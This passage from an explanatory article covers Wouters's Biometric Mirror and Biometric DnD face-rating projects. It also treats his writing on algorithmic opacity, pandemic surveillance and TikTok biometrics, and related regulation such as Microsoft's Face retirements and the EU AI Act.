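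McRae and Wouters made a new version for Nxt Museum in Amsterdam, which opened on 29 August 2020. The University of Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror's new technology temple in the Netherlands* describes three padded "shrines" where visitors consented to the analysis while their faces appeared on an "altar". Because of the pandemic, visitors controlled the installation with their own phones and small head movements. Afterwards, the museum emailed them their ratings and their "perfect" face. People could walk away from their results in the campus version, but the email gave museum visitors a lasting copy of a flawed readout, which several campus interviewees had worried about.

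Museum visitors have also chosen to see a work of art and expect it to challenge them, so the campus findings may not apply to them. Publicity did not always make the exhibition's purpose clear either. Nxt Museum promises that its *Biometric Mirror* will expose "both the accuracy and flaws" of the algorithms, which credits the software with more accuracy than Wouters did. Other venues showed the research version without McRae's set. Science Gallery Monterrey seems to have been one of them, since its description credits only members of the Melbourne research team.

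In *A(m)I beautiful?* (2020), published on Masters of Media, a blogger at the University of Amsterdam asked why the programmers had chosen those 14 characteristics and objected that the perfect face reflects a mainly Western standard of beauty. Both points are fair, and the makers would probably accept them, since the gallery's own text includes the question of whose version of perfection it is.

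*Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) analyses Biometric Mirror as one of nine artworks made with AI. It points out that the system's model relies on physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and groups the work with *ImageNet Roulette*, an app that labelled people's photographs with categories from a widely used image dataset, some of them slurs. Sivertsen and colleagues argue that applying such labels to visitors' own faces puts them in a "vulnerable position" that invites new perspectives on what these systems do. They interpreted the works and did not interview visitors. The campus interviews partly support their view, but the people who trusted the computer's verdict had evidently drawn a different lesson. The 2021 game prototype, with Melissa Rogerson as lead researcher, also followed on from Biometric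 Mirror, according to the University of Melbourne's *Are you a wizard or a fighter?*.

### What Microsoft has removed since

Microsoft, which had partly funded SocialNUI, has since withdrawn some of the functions that made such a system easy to build. On 21 June 2022 it stopped offering new customers the parts of its Face service that estimated emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It also required customers to apply for access to facial recognition.

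Microsoft's reasons overlap with the concerns behind Biometric Mirror. The company wrote that experts disagree on what "emotions" are, that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across regions and groups, and that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The announcement followed a company-wide review begun two years earlier, according to Fortune (2022). Microsoft credited internal and external researchers without naming Biometric Mirror, so there is no good reason to think the project caused the change.

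The withdrawal is also less complete than the announcement suggested. Microsoft's current documentation, *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers can request them for uses Microsoft considers responsible. From the start, the company kept an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

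The change directly affects age, gender and emotion, three of Biometric Mirror's 14 attributes. Ratings such as kindness, responsibility and weirdness came from the public dataset, and Custom Vision lets customers train a model on their own labels. Microsoft also plans to retire Custom Vision, which it will support until 25 September 2028. It gives no ethical reason for this and directs customers to other tools for training their own image classifiers.

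## A face-reading game and his published views on facial recognition

In 2021 Wouters and Melissa Rogerson, who studies games at the University of Melbourne, built Biometric DnD, an app that rated the face in a photograph and turned the photograph into a character for Dungeons and Dragons (D&D). In this role-playing game, a group makes up an adventure together, guided by a Dungeon Master. Players could play through the consequences of the app's ratings, whereas people whose faces Biometric Mirror rated were asked to imagine them.

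### From a face to a Barbarian

A D&D character has six core scores: strength, dexterity, constitution (roughly, toughness), intelligence, wisdom and charisma. Each runs from 3 to 18, the range of three six-sided dice. The player also picks a class, such as Wizard or Rogue, and an alignment, which combines lawful, neutral or chaotic with good, neutral or evil.

Rogerson and Wouters explain how the app replaced the dice and most of the choices. It first estimated personality traits from the photograph, including aggressiveness, weirdness and intelligence, which Biometric Mirror had not displayed. It then turned these traits into scores and an alignment, using links between traits and game attributes that the team had worked out with experienced players. It chose the character's class, or profession, from the highest scores, so a small error in one trait could change the class. The app made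 Rogerson a Bard, a performer who persuades people, and Wouters a stealthy Rogue.

The team invited D&D players to try the app during Melbourne Knowledge Week, and it generated more than 25,000 characters in just under a week. Over a quarter were Chaotic Evil Barbarians, fighters who draw on rage. The standard rules have twelve classes and nine alignments, or 108 combinations, so an even spread would give each less than 1%. Rogerson and Wouters joked about what this implied for Melbourne, but the app was also online and people could use it more than once, so the number of characters isn't a count of Melbourne residents.

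The researchers noticed from the photographs that the Barbarians tended to be fairly young and bearded, while the Wizards had nice smiles and glasses. This suggests what the software was responding to, but changing one feature at a time is a better test, and one player did roughly that at home. With a straight face he was a Chaotic Evil Druid with a charisma of 9 or 10. When he smiled he became a Neutral Good Bard with a charisma of 15, and when he frowned he became a Barbarian. A single player proves little about the whole system, but software that measured a lasting trait shouldn't give different results when someone smiles.

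Rogerson hoped the app would make it easier for beginners to start playing. She was also interested in how it reversed the usual game. People normally play someone unlike themselves, but here, she told the University of Melbourne, "the character takes on the role of the player". In their 2021 conference abstract, Wouters and colleagues said they wanted to explore what it is like to be "assessed and constrained" by facial biometric tools. D&D suits this goal well because a low intelligence score limits a character for a whole evening, whereas a Biometric Mirror user could forget the label a minute later.

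The two aims conflict, though. A beginner who just wants to play doesn't need a character that reflects them accurately. Rogerson and Wouters also wanted players to imagine a landlord in a trendy suburb turning them down for too little charisma, or an insurer charging them more because they looked irresponsible. They reported that many people seemed to have fun, but that is little evidence of whether anyone imagined such consequences.

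Rogerson, Sasha Soraine and Wouters returned to the project in *A Surfeit of Barbarians*, listed as a 2025 conference paper on the University of Melbourne page *Dr Melissa Rogerson*. The title presumably refers to the most common class. The 2021 totals show how the software sorted faces, but researchers have to watch the games or talk to the players to learn how being sorted affects play.

### Decisions that people can't appeal

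Wouters had been making the case behind these projects in magazine articles since 2018. In the first, published jointly by The Conversation and Pursuit, he and Vetere worried mainly about opacity. They wrote that companies and governments hold large, linked collections of personal data and analyse them with "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning outsiders can't see. People affected by a decision see neither the data nor the reasons behind it, so they can't tell whether it relied on wrong data, illegally collected data or a bad assumption, and they have no basis for an appeal.

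The article's examples include a traffic camera that wrongly detects speeding, causing a driver to lose their licence, and an algorithm that rejects someone for a university degree. Wouters and Vetere suggested two responses. One was explainable AI, software that explains its decisions in terms anyone can follow, which their colleague Tim Miller was researching. The other was to build interfaces that show the assumptions AI makes, and they gave Biometric Mirror as an example.

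Opacity is only part of the problem. A driver can dispute a speeding fine because the car had an actual speed, which a photograph or calibration record may help establish. Nobody can measure how responsible a face is. If an employer revealed how such a rating was produced, the applicant would find strangers' opinions of similar faces and still have no way to prove them wrong. An appeal also doesn't always require an explanation. The rejected student might benefit more from a right to have a person review the application afresh than from a clear account of how the algorithm reached its answer.

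Biometric Mirror gave no reasons for its ratings, so it demonstrated the problem more than the remedy. The D&D project's remarks about beards and glasses come closer to an explanation, because they give a bearded person classed as a Barbarian something specific to dispute.

Wouters and Vetere also thought the public urgently needed to join the debate. In *Judgmental A.I. mirror rates how trustworthy you are based on your looks*, Wouters told Digital Trends that ethicists, academics and technologists led most of the discussion. He thought people needed to know more about what AI can do and how it can go wrong, and to consider whether they want to embrace it at all. But public knowledge does not by itself prevent someone from losing a job to an algorithm, so the debate also has to produce enforced rules.

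Something like this later happened in Australia, where the consumer group Choice revealed in June 2022 that the retailers Bunnings and Kmart were using facial recognition in some of their shops. The privacy regulator opened investigations, and the Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in November 2024 and Kmart in September 2025, finding that both had collected shoppers' biometric information without consent. Bunnings had been looking for people it considered a risk to its staff and stock, and Kmart for refund fraud. In February 2026 a tribunal reviewing the Bunnings ruling accepted that the company could use the technology without consent to fight serious crime and protect people in its shops, but upheld the finding that it had not properly told customers about it.

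These cases support the argument for public debate, since the investigations came after a consumer group exposed a practice that few shoppers knew about. They support the argument about opaque decisions less directly, because they mainly concerned whether the shops could collect everyone's face, not whether a shopper could challenge a particular match.

### Surveillance after an emergency

In May 2020, Wouters and Kelly (2020) warned in *The danger of surveillance tech post COVID-19* that governments might keep the surveillance they were adopting to fight the pandemic. Suppliers were offering thermal cameras to detect fevers and software to identify people wearing masks. Some authorities could already find a person with a fever, trace their movements through CCTV footage, and notify others who might have caught the virus. Wouters and Kelly accepted that this was a worthy purpose, but wanted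 people to ask what would happen to the equipment afterwards.

They also worried about false positives, healthy people whom the system flags as ill. Even a fairly good camera can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers have a fever, and the camera catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 90 people with a fever and 495 without one, so about 85% of the people it stops will be healthy. An ordinary thermometer would clear most of them within a minute. The harm is much greater if, as Wouters and Kelly feared, an automated process acts on the result without such a check, or a government publicly shames the people flagged.

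Later events give their prediction mixed support. Australia shut down its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in August 2022, so emergency technology doesn't always stay. But Bunnings, an Australian retailer, began using facial recognition in 2018, before the pandemic, and justified it as a response to crime, which has no official end. Routine reasons like this may do more than emergencies to make surveillance permanent.

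The article also blurs the distinction between facial recognition and facial analysis. It defines facial recognition as systems that classify people or assess their character, then discusses cameras that identify people and track their movements. The dangers differ, since tracking becomes more threatening as it gets more accurate and makes it harder to move around unobserved, while a character rating can do harm because it is wrong.

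Wouters and Kelly wanted schools to teach young people how new technologies work and how they fail. They wrote that thousands of people had by then tried Biometric Mirror, at venues including schools, the World Economic Forum and the World Bank, but that facial recognition was still not widely understood. Schools seem a sensible place to start, although pupils who understand the technology usually still can't avoid the cameras.

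### Faces as entertainment

The next article, *TikTok captures your face*, appeared in Pursuit in July 2021. Wouters probably wrote it with Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at Melbourne, since his author page and Pursuit's *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson* both list it. The listings don't prove this, because his page also includes Paterson's *Should we work with or turn off AI?* (2019), which only mentions him and Biometric Mirror in an account of a festival panel. Wouters has made no known public statement on the risks of more advanced AI.

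TikTok had just changed its privacy policy for users in the United States. According to AppleInsider, the policy now allowed TikTok to collect biometric information "such as faceprints and voiceprints" from users' posts, and said it would seek permission "where required by law". Only five states had such a law. Pursuit (2021) notes that TikTok had recently agreed to pay US$92 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of facial recognition, while rejecting the allegations, and suggests that the company was spelling out its practices to avoid further legal action.

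The terms of the settlement make that suggestion more plausible. TikTok agreed not to collect biometric data unless it notified users and complied with Illinois's biometric privacy law and similar laws, according to Allison Fiedler of the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida. Adding a paragraph to a privacy policy is an easy way to notify people. Wouters and his probable co-author objected that a company can claim consent this way, from fine print that hardly anyone reads. They wanted Australian law to limit surveillance itself, and noted that TikTok had not applied the new terms in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland. Their point about fine print is strong, because users who do read the policy can't negotiate it, and people who appear in someone else's video haven't agreed to it.

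They also argued that entertainment apps normalise the capture of biometric data. Someone who regularly lets an app turn their face into a cartoon gets used to sharing their facial data, thinks less about the consequences and becomes more willing to take part in opaque data collection. They worried most about young people, who might express themselves less freely and whose sense of identity was still forming.

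Some TikTok users have become casual about identifying strangers. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* describes an account with 90,000 followers that took faces from other people's videos, ran them through off-the-shelf facial recognition and published the people's identities. In *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, Gilbert, Wei and Kotut studied a trend in which users ask other users to find someone they saw in public, usually for romantic reasons. In 60 videos, they found 19 people whom users had identified.

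A link between this and face filters is harder to show. The romantic searches rely on other users' knowledge, not necessarily on software, and people were trying to track down attractive strangers long before TikTok. Researchers would need to test whether people who use face filters become more accepting of surveillance than similar people who don't.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Wouters's own projects. Biometric DnD was an entertainment app that captured images of people's faces, and the team evidently kept photographs, since Rogerson and Wouters examined them afterwards. If playing with face analysis makes people less critical, the app's 25,000 funny characters could have done some harm. Wouters could answer that his projects explained their purpose and invited people to question the results, which TikTok had no reason to do. That difference is real, but nobody has measured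 whether it is large enough to reverse the effect, and some Biometric Mirror users still came away trusting the computer.

### Would it be acceptable if it worked?

Wouters objects to reading character from faces because it doesn't work and because, even if it did, people shouldn't use it to make decisions about others. He tends to make both objections together, but they need different evidence.

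Wouters and Kelly based part of their case on history, tracing physiognomy from the Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater through the English scientist Francis Galton to the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso. The idea is much older, as an ancient Greek treatise on it survives under Aristotle's name, but Lavater made it fashionable again in the 1770s. A century later, Galton, who championed eugenics (the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding), overlaid photographs of convicts, hoping to reveal the typical criminal face, but the blended faces looked more respectable than the individual ones.

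Lombroso claimed in 1876 that born criminals had recognisable physical features, such as large jaws. According to Wouters and Kelly, he later proposed laws to screen and isolate people in advance, and physiognomic ideas later influenced Nazi Germany. In 1913, before the Nazis came to power, the English prison doctor Charles Goring published a comparison of about 3,000 convicts with other people and found no physical criminal type.

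Wouters and Kelly saw the same ideas in a 2016 article, since withdrawn, on using AI to tell criminal faces from non-criminal ones, and in a 2020 article that claimed to detect criminal tendencies in a set of 5,000 greyscale portraits. The history is a good reason to worry about how people will use such claims, but it can't settle whether a new method works, because a method with a terrible history could still make correct predictions.

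A 2025 study by the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue weakens the simplest form of the accuracy objection, that faces carry no useful information at all. They used AI to estimate five standard personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 business school graduates. The estimates helped predict the rank of the school each graduate had attended, their pay and their career progress. They added about as much predictive power as grades and test scores did.

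But software could predict someone's pay without reading their personality. Graduates choose their LinkedIn photographs to impress employers, and the photographs also reflect clothes, grooming and perhaps money for a photographer. If employers who see these photographs favour people who look confident, software could predict success by learning that prejudice, and a company that hired with it would reinforce the prejudice. Predictions based on a pattern across 96,000 people can also easily be wrong about any one of them.

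One of Wouters's criticisms does not apply to the 2025 study, however. Biometric Mirror learned from strangers' ratings, whereas the study's model learned from people's own answers to personality questionnaires, which are imperfect but are at least about the person in the photograph.

The second objection therefore matters more as the software improves. Wouters's articles base it mostly on people's control over their own lives, including their ability to contest decisions about them, express themselves freely and keep some part of themselves from companies. A defender of the software could fairly reply that employers already use personality tests, and that every interviewer reads faces, probably badly. But a biased interviewer affects the applicants at one firm, whereas a popular program could turn the same person down everywhere. Applicants can also prepare for an interview or decline a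 questionnaire, but they can do much less about the shape of their face. Guenzel and his co-authors themselves raised concerns about discrimination and individual autonomy if employers used their method for screening.

Both objections also appear in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis and reliability of such systems. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students, which better software would not remove.

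The ban covers emotions but not character, so it is narrower than Wouters's concerns. If a European employer installed Biometric Mirror, the ban would apply to its readings of emotion and happiness, but probably not to its ratings for responsibility or weirdness. The act classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk and imposes other duties, such as human oversight, but it doesn't prohibit every attempt to judge an applicant's character from a photograph.
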